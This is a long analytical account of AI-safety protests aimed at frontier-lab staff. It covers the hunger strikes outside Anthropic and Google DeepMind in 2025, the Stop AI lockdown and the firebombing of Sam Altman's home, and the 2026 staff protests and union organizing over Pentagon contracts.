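A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* argued that hunger strikes are meant to attract public attention, since people may change their minds when they see someone suffer for a belief, and to coerce their target. The commenter ruled out coercion in this case and thought the strike unlikely to attract public attention, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and the news would mostly reach people who already agreed. The commenter also feared that publicity would encourage others to harm themselves.

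That forecast underestimated the attention the strike would get, since the national business press covered it within a week. The fear of imitation was better founded. Others were soon fasting in London, and in November 2026 another activist began a hunger strike outside Anthropic, as TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported. A second person in the thread had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, but thought the evidence might not apply to hunger strikes because they were so different.

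The strike could affect an employee who passes Reichstadter every morning in a way that neither of the commenter's two purposes quite describes. The employee sees him getting weaker and knows that their own company could end the strike. Each new number on the chalkboard makes it harder to treat the matter as somebody else's problem. His suffering also makes an abstract danger visible, and Wilkins took this to be part of Reichstadter's aim. An employee who already felt somewhat responsible for the danger might then feel responsible for him too, and want to do something about both.

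For this to work, the employee has to believe they can do something that helps. No ordinary Anthropic employee could end the strike, because Reichstadter was waiting for Amodei. Even if someone had resigned, condemned the company in public and done everything else in the statement, Reichstadter would have kept fasting. The most useful thing an employee could have done for him was to ask Amodei to go downstairs and talk to him, but Reichstadter doesn't seem to have asked staff for that.

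A hunger strike also raises a problem of consent, because the striker offers to eat if the target gives way, and the target never agreed to that bargain. Anthropic could say that Reichstadter chose to fast and could stop whenever he liked. In prison, by contrast, the authorities hold the striker and have a duty to keep them alive. A company that gives way to one hunger striker also has to decide what to do about the next, who may want the opposite. An employee who reasons like this may feel sorry for Reichstadter and still think it would be wrong to meet his demands. Some employees will feel manipulated, which is likely to make them less sympathetic to his cause.

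Reichstadter answered that he had not consented either. He said the labs were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives" and had no right to do so. If he was correct, Anthropic had imposed a much worse bargain on him than he was imposing on it. This is a good argument for the meeting he wanted, because people whose lives a company endangers can reasonably expect an explanation, whether or not they are fasting. It is a weaker argument for the demand to halt. His willingness to starve showed that he was sincere, but it couldn't show that Anthropic would make the world safer by stopping alone.

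He also made the appeal to conscience harder for staff to accept. He told the London striker the biblical story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. The remark left room for staff to act well, but it also compared their workplace to Sodom. On the ninth day of the protest, which had obstructed nobody, he told Wilkins that people should go and lock the companies' doors. He was still facing charges over the blockade at OpenAI.

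## The hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, September 2025

Reichstadter's fast outside Anthropic inspired another within a week. On Friday 5 September 2025, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in Pancras Square. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined him, probably a day or two later. They asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that the company would stop if its competitors did, which was much less than Reichstadter wanted from Anthropic.

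### Two short fasts

Trazzi, 29, had studied AI in Paris, done safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and worked as an engineer before turning to podcasts and videos about AI policy. He explained his reasons in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), a Business Insider essay based on a conversation with him. He feared future systems that could automate AI research and build ever more powerful successors without human oversight, though he did not think current models could directly cause a catastrophe. He thought the systems he feared would more likely than not arrive before 2030, and carrying on as normal seemed to him inconsistent with that belief.

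Trazzi also wanted to support Reichstadter, and said he probably wouldn't have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. He appears to have been the LessWrong commenter who, a few hours before Trazzi's fast began, argued that Anthropic was a better place for a hunger strike than OpenAI and predicted that strikes at other labs would probably follow. Someone who spoke to Trazzi beforehand summed up his plan as "If I do this, other people might". Sheremet soon began a hunger strike too.

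Sheremet copied Trazzi's demand word for word but put more emphasis on warning the public. He asked how anyone could expect communities to act appropriately when the people who saw the danger would "not even say it is an emergency". He said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

Trazzi announced the end of his fast on Thursday 11 September, its seventh day. The San Francisco Standard reported that he had fainted and that two doctors had recommended he stop. Earlier that week he had told a critic that he was watching his health, that medics at King's Cross were ready to help, and that the strikes so far seemed relatively safe. Sheremet was still fasting on Saturday 13 September. It is unclear when or why he stopped, though his own three-week limit would have run out before the end of the month.

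The person who had spoken to Trazzi beforehand told him that the strategy didn't work, because DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die. If he was willing, the cause would also lose someone useful. Nobody seems to have expected either man to starve to death, and Sheremet had announced a time limit, so DeepMind could wait them out. The fasts might still draw attention, embarrass Hassabis or start arguments among staff, but they could hardly force the company to do anything.

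### A promise to stop if the others stop

Trazzi's statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, began with the same broad appeal to managers, directors and employees that Reichstadter had made. He then asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if "all the other major AI companies" did the same.

Hassabis would have to make the commitment publicly right away, but DeepMind would have to stop only if the other labs agreed to. Trazzi said explicitly that he didn't want one lab to halt alone. He told Business Insider that if enough leaders made the same public commitment, it would lead to global coordination around a pause. Labs often say they cannot stop because their rivals won't. If one lab promises to stop when its rivals do, neither it nor its rivals can keep giving that reason.

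Whether such promises would stop any lab depends on what counts as agreeing. Suppose DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to halt once the other two agree. If a conditional promise counts as agreement, all three must stop as soon as the third makes its promise. If only an unconditional promise counts, each can wait for the others, and all three can keep building without breaking their word. Trazzi didn't specify which he meant, but his hopes for coordination make sense only on the first reading.

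Trazzi also described the promise in two different ways. In his statement, DeepMind would halt *development*, but he told Business Insider that he wanted Hassabis to say the company would not *release* any more frontier models if the others also stopped. A lab could keep the second promise while training ever more capable models and using them internally. The demand to halt development fits his reasons better, because the danger he feared most was a system that automates AI research, and a system can do that without being released.

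"All the other major AI companies" is vague too. In his essay, Trazzi named DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, few enough companies that agreement is imaginable. Including Chinese companies would make the condition much harder to meet, but excluding them might mean DeepMind had to stop while a serious competitor carried on. Trazzi also didn't say how long the halt would last or who would check that everyone had stopped. Hassabis could have made the promise without settling these questions, but the labs would have had to settle them before carrying it out.

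DeepMind could have made the promise and kept training and selling models the next day, whereas Reichstadter's demand would have required Anthropic to give up its main business while OpenAI and Google carried on. Mikhail Samin, who shared the strikers' fears but opposed the hunger strikes, thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that the other companies would agree unless the US government told them to. Another commenter thought the demand on DeepMind was clever because its condition would never be met, so DeepMind could accept it with little sacrifice, and perhaps even some benefit, and the movement would still get a major publicity win.

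Samin drew the opposite conclusion. He thought a promise that never takes effect helps only by making the company's position known, so the strikers should ask Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone. But the strikers could make both requests, and a government would find it easier to impose a halt if the companies had already said they would accept one. The promise might also have caused DeepMind more trouble than the commenter assumed. Hassabis ran a division of Google and would presumably have needed the parent company's approval, and politicians could have quoted the promise back at Google whenever they discussed regulation.

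Employees could also do more with this demand than with Reichstadter's. Trazzi asked them only to do everything in their power to stop the race, but the obvious step was to ask Hassabis to make the promise. They could do that at a staff meeting, in a message to a manager, or in a joint letter, without resigning or refusing any work. Whether or not a pause was likely, they could argue that DeepMind should be willing to stop if everyone else were, and a colleague who disagreed would have to explain why the company should keep going even then.

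### Conversations with DeepMind staff

There are more reports of contact with employees from the DeepMind strike than from Reichstadter's at Anthropic, but nearly all the DeepMind reports come from Trazzi. He wrote on LessWrong that he had received support from "all kinds of people on the street", including people who worked for Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. On X he reported talking to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, who led the project behind AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. A LessWrong commenter who relayed this described Silver as "vaguely sympathetic".

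Silver is the most interesting of the three because he was a star, and Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, thought a star's departure might matter to Google. But it is unclear what Silver was sympathetic to. He may have agreed that the race was dangerous, liked the idea of a conditional promise, or felt sorry for Trazzi, who hadn't eaten for days, without agreeing with him at all.

Trazzi made a stronger claim after the strike. *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), published in January, introduces a 22-minute documentary about the protest and says it had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". "Internal support" might mean that staff lobbied their managers, or that a few sent encouraging messages. Only lobbying would be evidence that the strike had started any organizing inside the company.

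No DeepMind employee seems to have publicly described talking to the strikers, and Silver doesn't seem to have commented. Trazzi's basic account is still believable. He was outside the office for a week, so it would be surprising if nobody from DeepMind had stopped to talk. An organizer inventing support would probably have claimed more than two employees and a vaguely sympathetic researcher. Trazzi also named Silver, who could have contradicted him.

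The three employees were also a small share of the staff. A union bid the following spring would have covered around 1,000 people tied to the London office, according to Fortune (2026). The three were not a random sample either, since an employee who thought the protest was ridiculous had little reason to stop and say so to a man on hunger strike. We can't tell from Trazzi's conversations what most of their colleagues thought, and nobody has reported that any of the three asked Hassabis for the promise, refused work or resigned as a result.

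Samin doubted that the conversations had changed anyone's mind. He pointed out that some people at DeepMind already put the chance of an AI catastrophe extremely high. They would sympathize with a man protesting about it, but might then continue the same work. He acknowledged that the strike could prompt them to raise the subject with colleagues. Those discussions would matter even if nobody's opinion changed, because worried employees may not know how many others feel the same way. Only people inside DeepMind could say whether the discussions took place.

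### The dispute on LessWrong

Samin objected to the hunger strikes themselves as well as to their effect on staff. He thought a hunger strike could be powerful when it had a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He didn't think these strikes met those conditions, because AI companies would not realistically give in to a handful of outsiders. He wrote that the strikers were "vibe-protesting". In his view, they felt that "some awful people are going to kill everyone", felt powerless, and had found something to do about it. He begged them not to risk their lives.

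Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he had never called anyone awful or presented Hassabis as a villain, and that he didn't feel powerless. He said he was helping an ally and found it "empowering" to say openly what he thought DeepMind should do and to get so much support.

The strikers' statements mostly support Trazzi's account of how they treated DeepMind's staff. He and Sheremet accused the companies of running a dangerous race, but they asked managers and employees to help stop it and insulted nobody. They also did not repeat the accusation of "reckless actions" that Reichstadter had made against Anthropic's staff.

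Samin had a better point about the tactic itself, arguing that a hunger strike is designed to make the target look bad for letting someone suffer, however politely the striker words the demand. A protester with a sign can say that a decision is wrong without implying anything about the character of the person who made it, which is harder to do while starving outside that person's office. One participant answered that the chief executives' failure even to comment was some evidence that they lacked empathy, which rather supports Samin's view of how hunger strikes work. Another thought it was fair to call some AI executives evil, but that Hassabis and Amodei were among the less likely to deserve it.

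It is harder to judge whether Trazzi acted out of powerlessness, since only he knows what he felt. But he seems to have been doing more than venting. He thought about which lab to target, wrote a demand that Hassabis could meet with one sentence, and stopped when doctors told him to. Samin later said his advice to think for five minutes was meant for future protesters, but he still believed neither Trazzi nor Reichstadter had thought carefully about how a hunger strike would achieve anything.

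The reports of staff conversations made one observer slightly more supportive. This person already thought the strikes were probably worthwhile because they drew attention to AI risk, and on hearing about Silver and the two employees wrote that this was better than expected and "I'm updating in favour of Michael". The reports relied entirely on Trazzi's word. The observer also suggested that if one chief executive responded to the strikers, those who stayed silent would look worse. Samin doubted it, but conceded that if Hassabis replied, a journalist might put the question to Amodei, who would then find it harder to avoid.

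The evidence is better on press attention. Samin had warned that American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely, and said he would somewhat change his mind if any of the coverage went viral in the US with a good message. Trazzi pointed to two Business Insider pieces and three interviews he had given in a single day, and later added The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News to the list. This was a lot of coverage for a two-man protest, but it fell short of Samin's test.

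The coverage also had mixed effects. Murrell (2025), in *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley*, quotes a Telegraph article that made the strikers' argument, noting that Hassabis and Altman had both signed a statement warning of extinction and that the industry had then invested hundreds of billions in new models. But the headline called the protesters "Anti-AI Doom Prophets". Murrell was not convinced that AI would wipe anyone out, and suggested that bias, job losses and surveillance might be better things to protest about. She is only one reader, but she reacted as Samin predicted: she learned from the strike how frightened the protesters were, but it didn't persuade her that their fear was justified.

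Trazzi and Samin had agreed to look back on the strike at the end of the year. Trazzi responded with the documentary, which he presented as the best account of the strike's main impact. A film made by one of the strikers can preserve events that reporters missed, but it can't show whether the strike did more good than harm, because that depends on what DeepMind's staff and leaders would have done without it.

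### Whether Hassabis has answered

DeepMind did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked about the strike, and Hassabis is not known to have answered the strikers while they were there. Trazzi had thought the promise was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about AI safety, and that a company like DeepMind would agree to it.

Hassabis had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later explained that only the signatories would have stopped, when "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and that nobody would have monitored the pause. Trazzi's condition partly meets the first objection, since DeepMind would not have to stop until the other companies agreed. But even a promise from every lab would not address Hassabis's other argument, that a long pause could make things worse. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, he argued,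 so many more people would be able to build dangerous systems when it ended.

Hassabis came closest to giving the strikers what they wanted at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed of the labs collaborating scientifically as AGI came near. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the question as also requiring every country to join, and reports that Hassabis said a pause would need international collaboration.

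This was a significant statement from the head of a frontier lab, but it was not the promise Trazzi had asked for. Hassabis said he thought he would *advocate* a pause, which is weaker than saying DeepMind would halt. He was answering a hypothetical question in an interview and didn't commit Google to anything. Still, employees who wanted the full promise could now ask him to make that answer company policy.

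There is no evidence that the hunger strike led to that answer. Chang's question closely resembled Trazzi's demand, and she may have heard of it, but people had been discussing a pause since 2023.

In July 2026 Hassabis made a more detailed proposal, calling for the US to set up a standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. This is closer to Samin's idea of asking the government to act than to Trazzi's, because the slowdown would depend on an official body finding a danger, not just on all the labs being willing. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis gave a reason for the timing that was unrelated to the protesters, calling the Trump administration's improvised crackdown on two Anthropic models the month before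 "a bit of a wake-up call".

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). As far as is known, he had not publicly made the promise by then. Trazzi had since made the same demand of other labs in his 2026 marches, but the decision at DeepMind would now fall to someone else.

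## Threats and violence against OpenAI, November 2025 to April 2026

On 21 November 2025, about two months after the hunger strikes, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside because it feared that one of Stop AI's founders might attack them. The following April, a man with no known connection to that threat allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone in it. Nobody at OpenAI was hurt either time, but the people under threat now included the ordinary employees whom protesters had been asking to quit.

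### The lockdown

The trouble began the previous Sunday with an argument inside Stop AI about the wording for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, the group's recently elected leader, said Sam Kirchner demanded access to its money that evening and punched him in the head several times when he refused. Hall said Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but also said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the police, but nothing came of it.

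Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing about the blockades. Stop AI members went to his apartment in West Oakland, found it unlocked and empty, and contacted the police again.

WIRED reported that police received a 911 call shortly before 11 a.m. about a man threatening to harm people at an address near OpenAI's offices. An archived police radio recording includes the suspect's name and an allegation that he may have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites.

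According to a message to staff on OpenAI's internal Slack that afternoon, Kirchner, "from StopAI", had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been at the company's buildings before. The communications team posted three pictures of him. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity", but that the company was still assessing the situation. OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing its logo.

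The next day, Stop AI said it had kept Kirchner from getting the money, expelled him, told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety, and taken steps to warn security at the major US labs. OpenAI may therefore have first heard about the danger from Stop AI. Even City Journal, which is published by a free-market think tank and is very critical of the movement, credited the group with alerting the police.

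The group's statement gives a confusing account of how dangerous Kirchner was. Members had been in touch with him on Thursday evening and didn't think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon. The group was also "unaware of any specific threat". But callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and his colleagues had made a series of emergency calls. Perhaps members disagreed about how seriously to take what he'd said.

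Stop AI also said it was "deeply committed to nonviolence" and wished no harm to anyone, including people who develop superintelligence. It told Kirchner that it cared about him, and finished with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found that slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people feared the group's co-founder would hurt them. In its own statement, PauseAI US condemned threats "categorically" and stressed that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded.

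Kirchner has not carried out any known attack. He apparently took his bicycle and left his laptop and phone behind, and two of his friends thought he was probably camping. About two weeks later, Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* reported that San Francisco police still feared he might target OpenAI employees. The warrant for his arrest is for missing the court hearing, not for the alleged threat. He was still missing when Wynd Kaufmyn's trial opened.

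### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. Goldman reports that he had tried to break the building's glass doors with a chair. Prosecutors say he told security guards that he wanted to burn the place down and kill everyone inside.

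The federal complaint alleges that he had kerosene, a lighter and a document about AI with him. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), the document referred to humanity's "impending extinction", stated a plan to kill Altman, and appeared to name other AI chief executives. Local News Matters (2026) reports that the document also included an appeal for others to join him and ended with a letter to Altman. The letter said that if Altman survived "by some miracle", he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

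State prosecutors accuse Moreno-Gama of trying to murder both Altman and a guard at the house. He is also charged with attempted arson and federal explosives offences, according to Hayek (2026), in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not asking for it at that point. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his preliminary hearing was set for 19 August.

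Gunfire near Altman's house two days later shouldn't count as violence against AI companies unless better evidence turns up. Police arrested two people and booked them for negligent discharge of a gun, and OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman. Some coverage still treats it as a second attack, and Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO*, says the gunfire struck Altman's home.

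### What the groups knew about the suspect

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with PauseAI and Stop AI online, although both groups say he was never a member. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" there, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

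According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events, and that it banned him after the attack. It also admits that a moderator started deleting his messages, as usually happens with a ban, before someone realized that investigators might need them. PauseAI probably would not have disclosed this if it were trying to hide a connection to him.

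His contact with Stop AI was shorter. The group says he introduced himself on its public forum, asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting after getting a firm yes. That was several months before the attack.

Both groups have strong reasons to protect themselves, but their accounts are specific enough for investigators to check against the messages. Kirchner had founded one of these communities, while Moreno-Gama, if the accounts are accurate, was a visitor to them.

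### Talking to staff afterwards

The November lockdown disrupted employees' day, but its effect on their willingness to listen to protesters is less clear. The commenter who described hundreds of anxious people didn't say how they knew, though anxiety would have been a normal reaction to those Slack messages. How long the advice about badges lasted is also unclear, as is what OpenAI changed at its entrances after either incident.

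The badge advice could have made appeals harder, because protesters outside an office can't easily recognize employees who aren't wearing a badge or company sweatshirt. The messages also linked the threat to Stop AI by name, hours after Kirchner had announced that he'd left. They mentioned that he had been on site before, which gave employees a reason to see his earlier protests as part of the danger.

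Protesters could still gather outside OpenAI's headquarters. Guido Reichstadter returned within two weeks, QuitGPT and Stop the AI Race both protested there in March 2026, and Stop AI planned to continue even after the firebombing. The employees who avoided eye contact with protesters in March may have been frightened, but people hurrying past protests did the same long before anyone threatened OpenAI.

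Press coverage of the April attack mostly quotes the company's leaders and spokespeople, so it is hard to tell what other employees thought. Altman wrote that he empathized with "anti-technology sentiments" but that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was harsher and blamed incendiary talk from "doomers", a common and usually hostile name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Employees who half agreed with the protesters now knew that a senior executive held people like them partly responsible for an attempt on Altman's life, which would probably make it more awkward to raise the subject at work.

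The attack didn't entirely stop lab employees from expressing concern. Three months later, many of them signed the July letter on pacing AI development. But they were addressing the government alongside colleagues, which is much safer than taking a leaflet from a stranger outside the office.

### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote after the attack that doomers should examine "what they have helped incite". If he meant that the main groups called for violence, he overstated the case, because they urged people against it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has followed both groups for years, made a better version of the argument when she told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young followers looking for a purpose, even if nobody suggests hurting anyone.

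She might be right. Suppose an activist says that a particular company will soon kill everyone, and that lawful protest isn't stopping it. Most people think they may use force against someone who is about to kill their family. A listener who believes the activist only has to add that force would work to conclude that it is justified. Nearly everyone will reject that premise or recoil from the conclusion. But if the audience is large enough, the activist can predict that someone will accept both, and that person can easily find the company's address.

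Kirchner seems to fit this pattern. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes a press release for the morning he disappeared, in which he says that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing "the murder [of] people I love". Stop AI already argued that the size of the danger justified breaking the law. That argument did not depend on the group's promise of nonviolence, so Kirchner could drop the promise without changing his other beliefs.

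Someone can believe that extinction from AI is likely and still have good reasons never to hurt anyone. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for many years, said, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Attacking an executive would not stop several companies and countries from building AI, and it would discredit the people trying to stop them by law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, adds that violence would be immoral even if it worked.

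It also matters whether the warning is true. If AI might kill everyone, people need to be able to say so, and the leaders of the labs have said it themselves. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, cited Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us" when she explained why she blocked OpenAI's doors, Gazetteer SF reported. It would be strange to accept the warning from Altman while he builds the technology but call it incitement when she repeats it to try to stop him.

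As for responsibility, a public forum can't choose who reads it. Stop AI told one man that talk of violence would get him banned, and it expelled the other and reported him to the police. If critics blame a group just as much after it takes such steps, the next group that is worried about a member has less reason to report him. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. PauseAI goes further, arguing that without peaceful movements there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone".

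I find the reply convincing for Moreno-Gama.

Thirty-four messages in two years are a weak connection, and Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows whether the rhetoric affected the suspect or whether he sought out the server because he was already afraid. If the suspect's lawyer is right about the psychosis, the case against the groups is even weaker.

Kirchner is a harder case, because Stop AI had given him a platform until that week. His exclusion also looks less than final, because Kaufmyn said in her livestreamed plea to him that she felt they could all "go forward in unity and fight this together". The plea was kind to a missing friend, but a group can't easily disown someone while inviting him back. Months earlier, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had insisted that Kirchner's time working on AI issues "in any capacity has to be over".

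PauseAI's claim that it prevents violence is plausible but almost impossible to test, since someone who calms down after joining a peaceful group doesn't make the news. Having peaceful groups available to them evidently wasn't enough for Kirchner or Moreno-Gama.

Activists can still warn about extinction while choosing how they talk about the people involved. Mowshowitz would keep "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which is a claim about cause and effect, but drop "murderer" and "evil", even for speakers who think the words are accurate. The distinction matters in appeals to staff because an engineer can argue with a prediction, or come to accept it and resign. An engineer who is called a murderer outside an office that has been through a lockdown is more likely to seek protection than to reconsider the job.

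Hall seems to have reached a similar view. He said after Kirchner disappeared that Stop AI would offer a more hopeful message "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary".

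## Military contracts in spring 2026: protest at OpenAI, union organizing at DeepMind

On 3 March 2026, between the November lockdown and the April firebombing, a few dozen protesters returned to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, this time to object to the company's new contract with the Pentagon. Some of them told employees to quit. Two months later, Google DeepMind employees in London responded to a similar contract by asking Google to recognize a union.

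### OpenAI's contract and its staff

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept wider military uses of Claude. Anthropic refused because it feared the changes would allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can strike targets without human oversight. On Friday 27 February the Trump administration said it was labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Within hours OpenAI had agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's position earlier that week (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

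Some OpenAI employees had taken a side before there was a contract to protest. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) dates their open letter, which Google employees also signed, to the Thursday. The signatories wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the two uses Anthropic had refused, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. An early count in The Decoder gives nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Fortune (2026) reported that there were nearly 900 by 10 March, and that employees of rival labs had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

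The letter didn't stop the deal. Altman told a staff meeting on Friday afternoon that an agreement was emerging, and OpenAI concluded it hours later, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. At least two employees then criticized it under their own names. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he didn't think "this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people saw the post. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that other employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with worried staff.

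Activists outside made a similar request in chalk. By Friday evening, according to Mission Local, they had surrounded the headquarters with messages including "Show the contract" and pleas to "do the right thing". A red chalk line representing the limits Anthropic had insisted on seemed to run around the whole building. Employees could ask to see the contract without quitting, and some evidently wanted to see it regardless of the protest.

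On 2 March, OpenAI announced changes to the contract. Altman admitted in an internal memo that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new terms ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with data the government had bought, such as phone locations. They also excluded military intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, unless OpenAI and the Pentagon modified the contract again. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new terms a significant improvement on surveillance, but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons.

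### The protest on 3 March

QuitGPT had scheduled its rally for 4 to 6 p.m. the next day, when many employees would be finishing work, according to KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026). Platformer put the crowd at about three dozen, Futurism's *Against the Machine* at about fifty, and the photo agency Snappr's *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* at 50 to 75. Local News Matters (2026) reported that security guards enforced strict boundaries around OpenAI's property, so the protesters chalked the sidewalk.

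"Quit your job!" was one of several slogans, and it's hard to say what the crowd as a whole meant by it. Most of the people Platformer interviewed used AI regularly, and several were devoted users of Claude. They would presumably have welcomed an OpenAI engineer's decision to resign and join Anthropic. David Krueger, who told the protesters that AI "will kill everybody", would see little benefit in a move to another frontier lab. Other protesters had come about electricity bills, lost jobs or billionaires.

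An organizer in a cardboard robot mask made a more thoughtful appeal. He told the reporter that he had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies, and added, "This isn't what we came to the Valley to do." He spoke as a former colleague who assumed that OpenAI's engineers had once had good motives. Someone already uneasy about the contract could agree with him and then choose whether to complain, refuse or leave.

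People hurried past the protesters at the door, and Snappr reported that some employees watched from the second-floor gym. None of the reporters quotes an employee's opinion of the protest, although several employees were by then speaking freely about the contract. One senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the contract, citing surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The protest can't have caused the changes to the contract, because OpenAI had announced them the night before. The letter, the public criticism by staff, the chalk and the boycott all came early enough to have contributed. Later that week Platformer reported that OpenAI was seeking "yet more safeguards". These may have been the changes it had already announced. If they were new, the few dozen protesters were only a small part of the pressure on the company by then.

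Some evidence suggests that the staff mattered most. Kahn thought that Altman and other executives had defended the deal online partly to calm their own employees. Dario Amodei went further in a leaked memo, claiming that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because "they cared about placating employees". Amodei was a rival in the middle of a fight, and he later apologized for the memo's tone and called it out of date. Still, he evidently found it plausible that employees' feelings had shaped a military contract, and nobody seems to have made the same claim about the protesters outside.

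### The union bid at DeepMind

DeepMind's staff had been unhappy for longer. In February 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Several hundred employees signed a petition against the change and Google ignored it, according to a DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork. Many also worried about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, because they suspected the Israeli military was using their work in Gaza.

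In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter opposing the deal. The signers came from Google as a whole, so the number doesn't show how strongly DeepMind's researchers felt.

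A vote in London a few days later gives a slightly better idea of staff opinion. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would let the union negotiate on behalf of the staff, and 98% were in favour. But only existing members could vote, so the result is weak evidence of support among the rest of the roughly 1,000 employees the union hoped to represent.

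The CWU then wrote to management, asking Google to recognize both it and Unite, another large British union. The CWU gave the company 10 working days to agree or to accept mediated talks. According to Computer Weekly, the union wrote that it hoped the legal procedure for forcing recognition would "not prove necessary".

The members wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the promise it had dropped. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds. The ZNetwork writer adds protection against redundancies caused by automation, a more traditional union concern.

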